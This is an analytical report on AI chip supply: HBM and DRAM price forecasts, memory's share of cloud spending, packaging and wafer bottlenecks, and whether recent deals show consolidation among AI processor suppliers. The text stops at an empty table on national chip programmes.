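TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, and prices for all DRAM, including HBM, to rise 15–20%. It then expects smaller increases, which EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists as 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would make ordinary DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint forecasts smaller increases, with prices settling around the middle of 2027. Neither firm expects prices to fall that year.

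TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 122%, partly because the more expensive HBM4 will grow from 31% of shipments to 51%. Its figures allow a rough estimate of how much this shift contributes. If HBM4 cost $2.05 per gigabit in 2026, older HBM must have averaged about $1.50. In October, TrendForce expected the previous generation, HBM3E, to cost $2.30–2.50 in 2027, about 60% more for much the same product. If HBM4 sold at the middle of its 2027 price range and the two kinds kept their 2026 shares of shipments, the average price would rise by nearly 80%. The remaining third of the 122% increase would come from the move to newer generations.

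Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts can be right only if Han's sources mean the memory left over for buyers without long-term contracts. If makers are holding memory back, the shortage could end sooner than factory schedules suggest, because they can release stock much faster than they can build a plant.

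### Long contracts and price ceilings

Buyers have committed to buying memory years ahead. North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements and then placed further orders, which TrendForce gives as the main reason for the third-quarter price rise. Sean reports that Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, and that the company's finance chief attributed the increase mainly to multi-year memory purchases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions that some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the chips.

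These agreements also make prices harder to interpret. Nearly half of all purchases now fall under price ceilings, according to TrendForce. If prices for half of a market have already reached their ceiling, an average increase of 10–15% means that the other half is paying 20–30% more. A slower rise in the average may therefore show only that more buyers are protected, and a company that needs extra memory outside its contract could face a much larger increase.

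Fear of shortage also adds to demand. In Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), TrendForce describes PC makers buying aggressively because they expect tight supply in 2027. Stockpiling memory raises prices now but reduces orders later. Some of 2026's demand is probably stockpiling, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

The contracts favour the largest customers. TrendForce expects Nvidia to take 42% of HBM in 2027 and Google 31%, which leaves 27% for AMD, Amazon and every smaller designer.

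### Whether finished systems are waiting

There is less evidence on the third test, and it suggests that chip designers respond to short memory supply more by redesigning than by waiting. 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, reports that designers of GPUs and other AI chips are considering stacks of eight DRAM layers instead of 12. According to TrendForce, they want to stretch limited supply and lower the cost of each system, and demand for AI has not weakened.

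박 (2026) reports in *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* that people in the industry gave the investment bank Cantor a more specific account at a memory trade show in August. They said that Nvidia was prioritizing eight-layer stacks so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs, and that makers had already sold all of 2027's HBM. These were informal remarks, and many people at the show sell memory. But the account fits TrendForce's forecast that eight-layer HBM4 will overtake 12-layer HBM4 in the second half of 2027.

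A chip the size of Nvidia's Rubin has 288 GB of memory in eight stacks of 12 layers. If each stack had only eight layers, the chip would have 192 GB, and the DRAM that now supplies 1,000 GPUs would supply 1,500. TrendForce expects shorter stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte, because each stack still needs its own base chip. The memory bill for each GPU would therefore fall by 20–27%, less than the 33% fall in capacity.

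The operator would lose much more than a third of the useful capacity. DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up 154 GB, so a 192 GB chip would have only 38 GB left for caches, enough for 106 conversations of 100,000 tokens, compared with 376 on the 288 GB chip. Accelerator shipments could look healthy in 2027 even if each chip served far fewer long conversations, so counting chips sold would understate the shortage.

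Phones and PCs show the effect of scarce memory more directly. TechRadar reports that shipments of both fell about 20% in the third quarter. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts 21% more servers, 7.8% fewer smartphones and 10.6% fewer laptops. AI companies can outbid phone makers for the same wafers, so memory currently limits phone and PC makers more than it limits the suppliers JPR counts.

### The HBM bill for one accelerator

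TrendForce gave its 2027 range for HBM4, $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, at the Seoul conference. Sean, EconoTimes and 장 (2026), in *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'*, all report the same figures. In early October TrendForce's upper figure was $5, so its range widened in about six weeks. The formula for one chip is:

HBM bill = capacity in gigabytes × 8 × price per gigabit

| Price per gigabit | Rubin, 288 GB | MI455X, 432 GB |
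|---|---|---|
| $2.05 (TrendForce's minimum for 2026) | $4,700 | $7,100 |
| $3.00 (low end for 2027) | $6,900 | $10,400 |
| $5.50 (high end for 2027) | $12,700 | $19,000 |

A rack of 72 Rubins would contain between $0.5 million and $0.9 million of HBM at 2027 prices, and a rack of 72 MI455Xs between $0.75 million and $1.4 million. These are the chip designers' costs, before they add their own margin.

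Cantor's contacts said that SK hynix had set its HBM4 price at $32 per gigabyte ($4 per gigabit) for Nvidia and $40 per gigabyte ($5 per gigabit) for AMD. At those prices, the memory would cost $9,200 for a Rubin and $17,300 for an MI455X, so AMD would pay 88% more for 50% more capacity. The MI455X's larger memory exposes AMD more than Nvidia to the price of HBM. Other reports put some SK hynix contracts in the low $3 range per gigabit, so the price gap between the two customers is less certain than the general rise in HBM prices.

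HBM was already the largest component cost of AI chips before these increases. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, when packaging made up 15%, the processor 13% and other parts the rest. If HBM prices rise 122% and nothing else changes, a typical chip's components will cost 77% more, and memory will account for 79% of the total.

### Memory's share of cloud spending

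TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that their total spending will rise 98% in 2026 and a further 50% in 2027.

TrendForce's public summary doesn't include a formula or a list of companies. TrendForce attributes memory's rising share of capital spending to contract prices and the amount of memory bought, so it probably multiplied the two and divided by capital spending. Server DRAM contract prices rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expects them to rise about 270% in 2026, a sixfold increase over 18 months. For server flash drives, the increase over the same period is about 4.5-fold. The total presumably includes HBM, even though cloud companies mostly buy it inside Nvidia's chips.

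Checking the estimate requires a dollar figure for spending. An outside estimate that Peddie quoted put AI infrastructure spending worldwide at $375 billion in 2025, so assume, as a round number, that the large cloud companies' capital spending was $400 billion. TrendForce's percentages then give the following:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | $792 billion | $1,188 billion |
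| Memory | $372 billion | $808 billion |
| Everything else | $420 billion | $380 billion |

The 2026 figure of 47% is possible but high. Adding Counterpoint's $97 billion for the first quarter to TrendForce's later figures, and assuming a 15–20% rise in the fourth quarter, gives DRAM revenue of about $670 billion for the year. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server memory modules make up 51% of DRAM supply by capacity, or about $340 billion at average prices. Gartner's forecasts for all chips imply roughly another $210 billion for other memory, mostly flash. Even if half of that goes into servers, the large cloud companies would have to buy about five-sixths of the world's server memory to reach 47%. Other companies also run AI data centres and ordinary servers, so the true share may be somewhat lower. The higher the figure used for 2025 spending, the less plausible 47% becomes.

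The 2027 figure has a problem that doesn't depend on the assumed $400 billion. If spending rises 50% and memory's share rises from 47% to 68%, spending on everything else, including processors, networks, buildings and power equipment, falls by 9%. Yet TrendForce expects shipments of AI chips to rise 54% in 2027. Companies could hardly install that many more chips while spending less on everything except memory.

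The growth in memory spending is believable. TrendForce's shares imply a rise of about 2.2-fold. The supply of server DRAM and HBM should grow 27%, so average prices would have to rise about 70%. Even with TrendForce's modest quarterly rises, the average price of server DRAM would be about 45% higher in 2027 than in 2026, because most of 2026's increases came early in the year and prices kept climbing. HBM prices would be up 122%, so the average increase across the two could easily be 70%.

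The more likely mistake is in total spending. If memory spending grows as TrendForce expects and other spending grows in line with chip shipments, total spending rises 84%, and memory takes 56% of it. TrendForce writes that cloud companies may have to raise their budgets further. By November it had raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth from 50% to 60%, though non-memory spending would still fall by 3% if memory still took 68% of the total. But budgets can rise only so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that they must borrow, draw on savings or cut something else, and expensive memory could reduce what they spend on other equipment.

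Readers of JPR's report can safely conclude that memory accounts for about half, or slightly less, of what the large cloud companies spend on new equipment and buildings, and that its share is rising. The 68% figure needs a fuller explanation before anyone uses it for budgeting.

### Packaging, wafers and power

According to Epoch AI, the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 was in advanced packaging rather than memory. In this step, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC joins a processor to its HBM stacks on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the tighter limit during 2025. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the tighter limit through 2027.

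TrendForce's forecasts for the end of 2027 point the same way:

| | Wafers a month before expansion | End of 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacking, Samsung and SK hynix | 380,000 | 540,000 | 42% |
| Advanced packaging | 150,000 | 275,000 | 83% |

Packaging capacity is growing about twice as fast as memory capacity. The comparison leaves out Micron, and a packaging wafer is not equivalent to a memory wafer, so the growth rates matter more than the totals. The growth rates don't show how much spare capacity each step had to begin with. Designers who switch to eight-layer stacks will also need more packaging. In the Rubin example, making 1,500 GPUs from the same DRAM would require 50% more processors and 50% more packaging work, which would use up a large part of the added packaging capacity.

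Memory and packaging also overlap. To make HBM, manufacturers thin DRAM chips, drill connections through them and bond them into a stack. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* argues that such packaging steps increasingly constrain HBM production. If stacking is the bottleneck, an extra DRAM factory wouldn't produce more HBM until someone built more stacking lines too.

A widely quoted estimate from Epoch AI is weaker evidence of an HBM shortage than it looks. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of leading-edge processor chips, and concludes that HBM and packaging were the main bottlenecks. But hardly anyone else buys HBM, especially since US export controls cut off most Chinese customers, so the four would take more than 90% of it even during a glut. The estimate is better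 evidence that processor chips were not the main bottleneck, because most leading-edge wafers go into phones and PCs, and AI companies could get more by outbidding the makers of those devices.

That escape is narrowing. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, and AI chips will take a growing share of that capacity. The Eugene analyst said in October that TSMC couldn't handle all its orders and that some were moving to Intel and Samsung. Leading-edge wafers are therefore the most likely to replace memory as the main limit.

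Shortages of electric power and finished buildings are harder to judge because they vary from place to place. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Some companies can therefore obtain power and buildings quickly, though the largest site is weak evidence about the average one. If cloud companies generally lacked room for the chips they already owned, they would have little reason to pay twice as much for HBM in 2027. They might still buy early to secure supply for buildings due later, so strong memory orders weaken the case that power is the main limit but do not disprove it.

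Ordinary servers were also short of processors in 2026. TrendForce reports that when these processors became easier to get, cloud companies bought more memory modules to go with them, which made the memory shortage worse.

### How fast computing power is growing

Scarce memory has not stopped the industry from growing. According to Epoch AI's October figures, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find it statistically significant and offers another explanation, a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

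The slowdown from sixfold to 2.5-fold isn't good evidence of a memory limit. Growth in 2023 started from a small base, and the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100 chip produced an unusual surge. Epoch AI's own account also puts the packaging shortage before the memory shortage.

Chips can deliver more computing power without a matching increase in memory, so this measure may miss part of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold, so much of the increase in capacity came from better use of each chip. During the shortage, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled.

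JPR's claim that memory sets the industry's pace is a fair description of 2026 if "pace" means the speed of growth, because the industry would probably grow faster with more memory. Demand seems strong enough for that, as *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. It would be wrong to conclude from JPR's claim that the supply of AI computing is flat, or that only a memory breakthrough can increase it.

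### Signs that the limit has moved

A fall in HBM prices alone wouldn't show that memory had stopped being the limit, because prices would also fall if customers bought fewer AI systems. Several signs together can distinguish the two cases.

| Sign | Memory is still the limit | Another part is now the limit | Demand has weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM prices in new contracts | Rising or high | Falling | Falling |
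| Unused memory at chip designers | Little | Growing | Growing |
| AI chip shipments | Rise when memory deliveries rise | Rise when the other part's deliveries rise | Flat or falling |
| Memory on each chip | Designers cut it | Designers restore it | Little change |
| Waits for packaging and leading-edge wafers | Steady | Longer | Shorter |

Prices for extra orders outside existing contracts should move first, because buyers and makers agreed the contract prices months or years earlier. A return to 12-layer stacks would be a particularly good sign, because it would mean designers were choosing to put more memory on each chip once they no longer had to save it.

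The flash shortage may ease before the DRAM shortage. TrendForce said in August that it expected flash prices to start falling in the second half of 2027, though Cantor's contacts saw no sign of weakening demand. Operators who store old caches on flash could therefore get relief earlier than those who need more HBM.

In 高 (2026), *記憶體合約價飆升 預估明年占主要CSP資本支出比重高達68%*, TrendForce forecasts that some new memory factories will increase output in the second half of 2027. Together with better manufacturing processes, they account for the 27% growth in server DRAM and HBM supply that year. In 황 (2026), *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수"*, however, the research firm Omdia expects full production at the important new factories to start only in 2028 and 2029, and HBM prices to fall from 2030. A buyer who needs racks before then should ask the supplier how much HBM it has under contract for them, and whether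 the delivered chips could have less memory than specified.

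## Telling consolidation from ordinary turnover

Scarce memory favours the largest chip designers, which can sign supply contracts years ahead, so one might expect smaller ones to start disappearing. In its October summary, Jon Peddie Research writes that "consolidation has started". But companies enter and leave this industry in ordinary years too, so a reader needs to know:

- how many suppliers entered and how many left, over at least a year
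- whether each deal removed an independent supplier
- what share of sales the largest suppliers hold, and whether it is rising

The number of suppliers in a market and their shares of sales can change independently. Suppose a market has 100 suppliers and the largest has 40% of sales. If 20 tiny suppliers with a combined 1% of sales close, the number of suppliers falls by a fifth, but customers hardly notice. If all 100 survive but the largest raises its share to 70%, customers depend far more on one company even though the number of suppliers hasn't changed.

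### Which deals remove a supplier

JPR lists eight events under its consolidation theme. The table adds Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq, which is older but bears directly on the claim.

| Event | Status in early December 2026 | Removes an independent supplier? | Main market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microchip buys Hailo | Completed 21 September, price undisclosed | Yes | Devices |
| Analog Devices buys Alif | Completed by 13 November, $1.35 billion plus up to $200 million | Yes | Devices |
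| Syntiant files for a Nasdaq listing | Filed 6 July, without a price or date | No | Devices |
| Enflame lists in Shanghai | Trading since 11 September | No | Data centres |
| Qualcomm grants Amazon a warrant | Signed in September, runs to 2036 | No | Data centres |
| Euclyd, Efficient Computer and Oxmiq Labs raise money | Rounds closed | No | Various |
| Nvidia licenses Groq's technology | Agreed December 2025, product in full production | In practice, probably | Data centres |

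Only two of JPR's eight events ended a company's independence, and even those two may not have lowered the count. If the buyer had no AI processor before, it takes the start-up's place on the list. Similarly, AMD had hardly any graphics business of its own when it bought the graphics chip maker ATI in 2006, so customers still had as many suppliers to choose from.

The two purchases also had different causes. *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Hailo, an Israeli maker of chips for cameras and robots, had raised $344 million and reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2021. Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* reports that Hailo sold for a small amount after struggling to earn significant revenue. Calcalist's *Microchip acquires Hailo after Israeli AI chip startup's dramatic fall* also describes layoffs, emergency loans and a failed merger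 with a SPAC, a shell company created to take a private firm public. Microchip (2026) announced the agreement in July without disclosing the price and said it expected no material effect on its own results. Microchip's *Press Releases* page dates the completion to 21 September.

Alif looks like a healthier business. Analog Devices (2026), which makes chips that measure and process physical signals, agreed in September to pay $1.35 billion in cash for Alif, plus up to $200 million more if later conditions are met. Alif's chips were already in production for consumer and industrial customers. JPR's summary describes an agreement to buy, but Evertiq's *Analog Devices completes acquisition of Alif Semiconductor* (2026) reported on 13 November that the deal was complete. Both purchases count as exits, but only Hailo's fits JPR's argument that too many suppliers are competing for too few customers.

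A product can also stay on the market after its maker exits. Hailo had more than 100 customers, and Peddie expects Microchip to keep selling Hailo's chips as a separate line. Microchip is known for supporting products for decades, which could suit a factory that plans to use the same camera for 15 years.

### Listings and funding rounds

Syntiant sells low-power processors and sensors for devices. Its IPO filing discloses figures that most start-ups keep private. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $64.5 million and a net loss of $20.9 million, according to WDEZ's *Semiconductor and software company Syntiant Corp files for US IPO* (2026). Revenue was 3% lower than a year earlier. Much of the business is not AI processors. Syntiant bought a microphone business from Knowles in December 2024, and Blackwood, in *Syntiant files for edge AI IPO*, describes the company as heavily dependent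 on it.

When it filed, Syntiant (2026) warned that it might never complete the offering, and JPR's October summary still mentions only the filing. If the offering goes ahead, it could lead to consolidation later, because SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Syntiant may spend some of the proceeds on acquisitions.

A planned stock market listing is weak evidence that a company will stay independent. In the spring, heise's *AI chip start-ups* (2026) named Cerebras and Hailo as start-ups seeking a listing. Cerebras has since gone public, but Hailo now belongs to Microchip.

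Enflame, which makes data-centre chips, was the last of four Chinese chipmakers known as the "four little dragons" to go public, after Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren. Chi (2026), in *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies*, reports that it sold 43.04 million shares at 142.18 yuan each. The sale raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $911 million) and valued the company at 61 billion yuan. *Enflame's Stock Almost Triples in Value as Tencent-Backed Chipmaker Debuts in Shanghai* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the price had risen 179% by the end of the first day. That implies a value of about 171 billion yuan.

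But Enflame depends on one customer, the Chinese internet company Tencent, which is also an investor. Dina (2026) reports in *Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame nearly triples in its Shanghai debut* that Tencent supplied 84% of Enflame's revenue in 2025. If Tencent halved its orders and nothing replaced them, Enflame would lose 42% of its revenue. Enflame counts as an independent supplier because nobody else owns it, but its survival as a chipmaker may depend largely on Tencent.

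JPR's summary gives no funding amounts for Euclyd, Efficient Computer or Oxmiq. Such funding postpones an exit but doesn't prevent one, as Hailo shows. Euclyd's €200 million round mainly shows that investors are still willing to wait for a chip due in full production in 2028.

### How Amazon's warrant works

A warrant gives its holder the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. *Amazon bets $60 billion on Qualcomm* (Peddie, 2026) takes the terms of Amazon's warrant from Qualcomm's regulatory filing. Amazon can earn the right, in stages, to buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each until September 2036. Some 3.75 million shares, or 15%, became available at once in return for initial purchase commitments. Amazon earns the rest by signing agreements, placing binding orders and paying for Qualcomm's server chips, systems and services, and would have to spend $60 billion to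 earn them all.

The warrant's value to Amazon when it buys the shares is:

gain = shares earned × (market price − $161.26)

The warrant works like a rebate whose size depends on Qualcomm's share price. If Amazon had earned all 25 million shares and Qualcomm traded at $200, Amazon would gain $969 million, or 1.6% of the $60 billion it had spent. At $250 it would gain $2.2 billion, or 3.7%, and at $150 it would gain nothing.

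Peddie explains in the text of his article that $60 billion is only the upper limit and that Amazon has not promised to spend it, although the headline suggests a bet of that size. Even if Amazon spent the full amount evenly over ten years, that would be $6 billion a year, less than 3% of the $224 billion that TechInsights expected the world to spend on data-centre AI processors in 2025.

This deal does not eliminate any supplier. Qualcomm is best known for phone chips, so a large data-centre customer makes it a stronger competitor to Nvidia. Similar deals could still hurt small suppliers in the long run. In August, Marvell, another large chip company, gave Google a warrant for about 59 million shares, worth up to $12.2 billion. A start-up has no listed shares to offer, so it would struggle to match such an incentive.

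### Why Nvidia's licence from Groq resembles a purchase

Nvidia and Groq agreed a $20 billion deal in December 2025. ifeng's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026) reports that Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology and hired several of its key employees. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, became Nvidia's chief software architect.

Groq still exists after its licensing deal with Nvidia, so a count of legal entities would include it. But a chip supplier needs new products to stay competitive, and developing them takes engineers who understand the current design and its software. If the most important of those engineers work for Nvidia, Groq will struggle to compete with the chip that Nvidia now sells under the Groq name. Nvidia had that chip in full production eight months after the deal.

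This kind of deal also helps the buyer, which can take the technology and the people without the company's debts and leases, and may avoid a merger review. US antitrust law required Analog Devices to observe a waiting period before completing its purchase of Alif, but it doesn't normally require one for hiring people or for a non-exclusive licence.

Nvidia had used a related method in 2000, when it agreed to buy the patents, brands and chip stocks of 3dfx, a rival maker of graphics chips, but not the company itself. 3dfx then wound down. A count of company takeovers would have missed its exit, one of the most important in the graphics industry.

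Reporters disagree about how to classify Groq. ifeng's article calls Nvidia's deal with Groq its largest acquisition, while heise lists Groq both among the working start-ups and among those that other companies have acquired. A practical rule would be to count Groq as a supplier only if it releases another chip of its own. By that rule Groq has probably left the market, which matters far more to data-centre buyers than the exits of Hailo and Alif.

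Nvidia still has competition in very fast inference. Cerebras chips run an OpenAI service with a promised speed of 750 tokens a second, and AMD plans to combine its racks with Cerebras's hardware.

### Exits and entries in JPR's own figures

In July 2025, Peddie wrote that consolidation "looms", and the JPR edition that Wong quoted in January treated it as under way. Yet the supplier count in October's edition was higher than in either of those editions.

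The total could rise even if many companies exited, so it helps to separate the companies JPR has ever listed from those still operating. In September, Peddie described an "overcrowded population" of 181 companies, of which 25 had been acquired and two had shut down. Subtracting those 27 leaves 154, which matches October's count, so the 181 evidently includes companies that no longer compete.

| Date | Ever listed | Acquired or closed | Still operating |
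|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 167 | 21 | 146 |
| 24 September 2026 | 181 | 27 | 154 |
| 4 December 2026 | 191 | 29 | 162 |

JPR recorded eight exits and a net gain of 24 names in about 11 months. Eight exits from 146 suppliers is an annual rate of about 6%.

As with earlier rises in the count, some of the 24 names may be older companies that JPR had missed. The true number of suppliers fell only if fewer than eight of the 24 are new to the industry. That is possible, because JPR hasn't published their founding dates.

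The pace of acquisitions is ambiguous too. In two accounts from 2025, Peddie put the average since 2022 at three a year. The count of 21 acquired companies in Jon Peddie Research's January 2026 press release implies four more by late September. If acquisitions happened at random at an average of three a year, four or more would occur in nine months about one time in five.

However, Peddie counted failures among the 21 in an article published in Electronic Design the same month. If the 21 included the two closures, there were six acquisitions in the nine months, which would happen by chance only about one time in 40. A customer with access to JPR's database could settle this by sorting the acquisitions by date.

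JPR's count of stock market filings is less useful. It fell from 17 in January to 14 in September, even though Syntiant filed in between. A running total of filings can't fall, so JPR must have corrected its list or changed what it counts.

### Whether the deals are an early sign

Deals plausibly come before a fall in the number of companies. Hailo reached a billion-dollar valuation in 2021 and lost its independence five years later. A struggling start-up can cut staff, borrow and look for a buyer while remaining on JPR's list. Some probably stop work without announcing it. Two closures among 181 companies is very few for an industry where many have little or no revenue, so the list may include companies that are no longer active.

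The age of the start-ups supports the same conclusion. Most were founded in 2018 or earlier, though Peddie has put the share at both 54% and 75%. Venture capital funds typically aim to return money to their investors after about ten years, so many of these companies' backers will want a sale or a listing in the next few years, whether or not the chips are selling well.

The evidence against consolidation is that investment and new companies are still arriving. Euclyd and Axelera, another European chip start-up, each announced a funding round of more than $100 million in the week that Microchip completed its purchase of Hailo. Enflame's first day of trading will also have encouraged other companies to list instead of selling themselves. While investors remain this willing, start-ups that would otherwise run out of money can often keep going, and new ones can still raise money.

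On balance, the evidence fits ordinary turnover with somewhat more acquisitions than usual. It doesn't yet show a lasting fall in the number of suppliers. JPR could well be right that the number will fall but early about when, as it evidently was in January.

The best test would be to take the 146 companies that JPR listed at the end of 2025 and check each December how many still develop and sell their own AI processors. Because the group is fixed, later additions to the database couldn't affect the result. If about 6% leave each year, 129 will remain at the end of 2027. If far fewer remain, the consolidation described in the October report will have gone beyond ordinary turnover.

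### What the 2030 forecast requires

In its first-quarter release, Jon Peddie Research (JPR) projected that roughly 25 specialised AI processor companies would remain by 2030. heise takes this to mean that the 99 start-ups JPR then counted will shrink to 25. That reading is sensible because many of the 36 public companies, such as Microsoft and Tesla, do not specialise in chips.

The industry would then have to lose 74 start-ups between the end of March 2026 and the end of 2030, or about 16 a year. The next table shows the results of other rates of loss if nobody founded another start-up in that time.

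| Start-ups lost each year | Left at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 3, Peddie's usual average for acquisitions | 85 |
| 7, his average in Electronic Design | 66 |
| 9, roughly the rate of all exits in 2026 | 56 |
| 16, the rate the forecast needs | About 25 |

New start-ups would make the target harder to reach. If five were founded each year, about 21 existing ones would have to disappear annually instead of 16.

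The figure of seven acquisitions a year is doubtful. Over the four years from 2022 to 2025, that rate would give 28 acquisitions, more than the 21 acquisitions and failures that Peddie counted in the industry's whole history. Counting only 2023 to 2025 gives 21, but that would mean no company was acquired or failed before 2023.

At three acquisitions a year, buyers would absorb only about 14 of the 74 start-ups. The other 60 would have to close or give up AI processors, and JPR had recorded just two closures by September. For acquisitions alone to absorb all 74, the 36 public companies would have to buy two each on average. So the forecast depends mostly on a wave of failures that has not begun, and JPR's list of deals is of little use in judging how likely that wave is.

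A reader can check the forecast before 2030. If the decline is steady, about 87 start-ups would remain at the end of 2026, 72 at the end of 2027 and 56 at the end of 2028. JPR's last two quarterly announcements didn't divide the total into start-ups and public companies, so a customer would need to ask for the split. It's also worth asking how JPR counts a start-up that lists its shares, because moving it to the public group would lower the number of start-ups without any supplier disappearing.

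JPR's shorter-term forecast already looks doubtful. In January, Peddie wrote in Electronic Design that the number of standalone suppliers would shrink by 40% "over the next year or two", which would take it from 146 to 88. By December it had risen to 162, so 74 companies would have to leave the list in the next 14 months for the forecast to come true. In the January article, he thought the likely survivors were the six start-ups with more than $1 billion each in funding, but a few months later he projected 25 survivors.

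### The comparison with 3D graphics chips

JPR bases its forecast partly on the history of 3D graphics chips and XR (virtual and augmented reality), where many companies entered and few lasted. It expects AI processors to follow the same pattern. heise notes that very few companies develop 3D graphics chips today. Peddie has followed that industry for decades, which gives the comparison some weight.

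As in PC graphics, an AI chip supplier has to pay for chip design and software before it sells anything. That cost is much the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so companies with large sales have a lower cost per customer. According to heise, other experts say that many AI chip developers underestimate how much work it takes to write competitive software. In PC graphics, shared programming interfaces let one game run on many makers' chips. An AI chip company usually has to provide more of the software itself, which should make survival harder.

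But PC graphics was largely one market, in which most suppliers wanted to sell to the same computer makers and game players. AI processors go into earbuds, cars, factory cameras and data centres, and a chip designed for one of these is often useless in another. Graphics became less concentrated once phones needed it, because Arm, Imagination and Qualcomm all developed graphics designs for phones. If each AI market ended up with only four or five specialists, the five markets that JPR described in its first-quarter release would have 20 to 25 companies in total. That happens to match the forecast, but JPR has not published a calculation of this kind.

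Large customers may also behave differently from PC buyers in the 1990s, who could not create another supplier when they disliked the existing ones. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Amazon now has a financial reason to buy from Qualcomm. Governments can also keep suppliers in business. The graphics comparison is therefore a good reason to expect most of the start-ups to disappear eventually, but a poor guide to how many will be left in 2030.

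### Devices and data centres

Hailo, Alif and Syntiant all make chips for devices. They don't compete for the work in the earlier rack comparisons, such as serving a coding assistant to hundreds of users. A company choosing between Nvidia's Vera Rubin and AMD's Helios had the same options after Microchip bought Hailo as before.

For a company that builds cameras or robots, the evidence of consolidation is stronger. NXP, a large maker of chips for cars and industry, bought Hailo's competitor Kinara about 18 months before the Hailo deal closed. Peddie writes that the two deals leave three independents, with four established companies "circling". If his group is complete, it has shrunk by 40%, from five to three. The group is small and he chose it himself, but its suppliers compete for some of the same customers, so the fall is more informative than a change in the count of all 154.

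Acquisitions may be more common in devices because more start-ups have moved into those markets. In September, Jon Peddie Research wrote that most founders had accepted that they wouldn't catch Nvidia and had turned to chips for devices. Microchip, NXP and Analog Devices already have thousands of customers in those markets and could use an AI processor to complete their product range.

Most of the data-centre events on JPR's list favour competition. Enflame raised money and stayed independent, and Qualcomm gained a major customer. The clearest loss, Groq, came three quarters before the period the report covers.

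Even so, sales of data-centre chips are highly concentrated. TechInsights put the market for AI processors and accelerators at $48 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Nvidia reported $33.8 billion of data-centre computing revenue for its quarter ending that July, which would be about 70% of the market. The true share is probably different, because the two quarters are a month apart and Nvidia's figure includes parts of complete systems as well as chips.

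Concentration can also be measured from companies' purchases of HBM. A standard measure is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. TrendForce forecasts that Nvidia will account for 42% of purchases in 2027 and Google for 31%, so these two alone would contribute 42² + 31², or 2,725. US antitrust authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If 162 suppliers had equal shares, the result would be 62.

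Comparing Nvidia's 42% share of memory with its 70% share of sales doesn't show that its position is weakening, because the figures describe different years and Google uses many of its chips in its own data centres instead of selling them. To tell whether concentration is rising, a reader would need the same measure over several consecutive years. Google's rapid growth in 2026 suggests that Nvidia's share could be falling while the two companies' combined share rises.

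Almost none of this would show up in the number of suppliers. If AMD or Google stopped offering chips to outside customers, JPR's count would fall by at most one, but rack buyers would lose one of their very few alternatives to Nvidia.

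## Weighing the effect of national chip programmes

Jon Peddie Research's fourth theme is that "AI sovereignty is reshaping supply". Sovereignty here means being able to obtain AI processors without a foreign government's permission. The firm names Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China; SiPearl, Axelera, Euclyd and the Æther consortium in Europe; and Fujitsu in Japan.

The theme of national chip programmes bears on each of the other three themes. Government money can keep a supplier in business, and so can a home market that foreign rivals can't fully serve. Export rules help determine who can buy HBM and the fastest racks. Designers who can't use the best factories have to link more chips together, so inference becomes a system problem for them sooner.

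### What to ask about a national chip

An announcement can describe anything from a plan to a hundred thousand chips at work, so a reader should ask:

- Is the chip still a design, has the supplier shipped it, or do customers run it in large numbers?
- Who makes it, and could a foreign government stop that factory from doing so?
- Which memory does it use, and who supplies it?
- Which models run on it?

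| Chip | Status in early December 2026 | Maker | Memory | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
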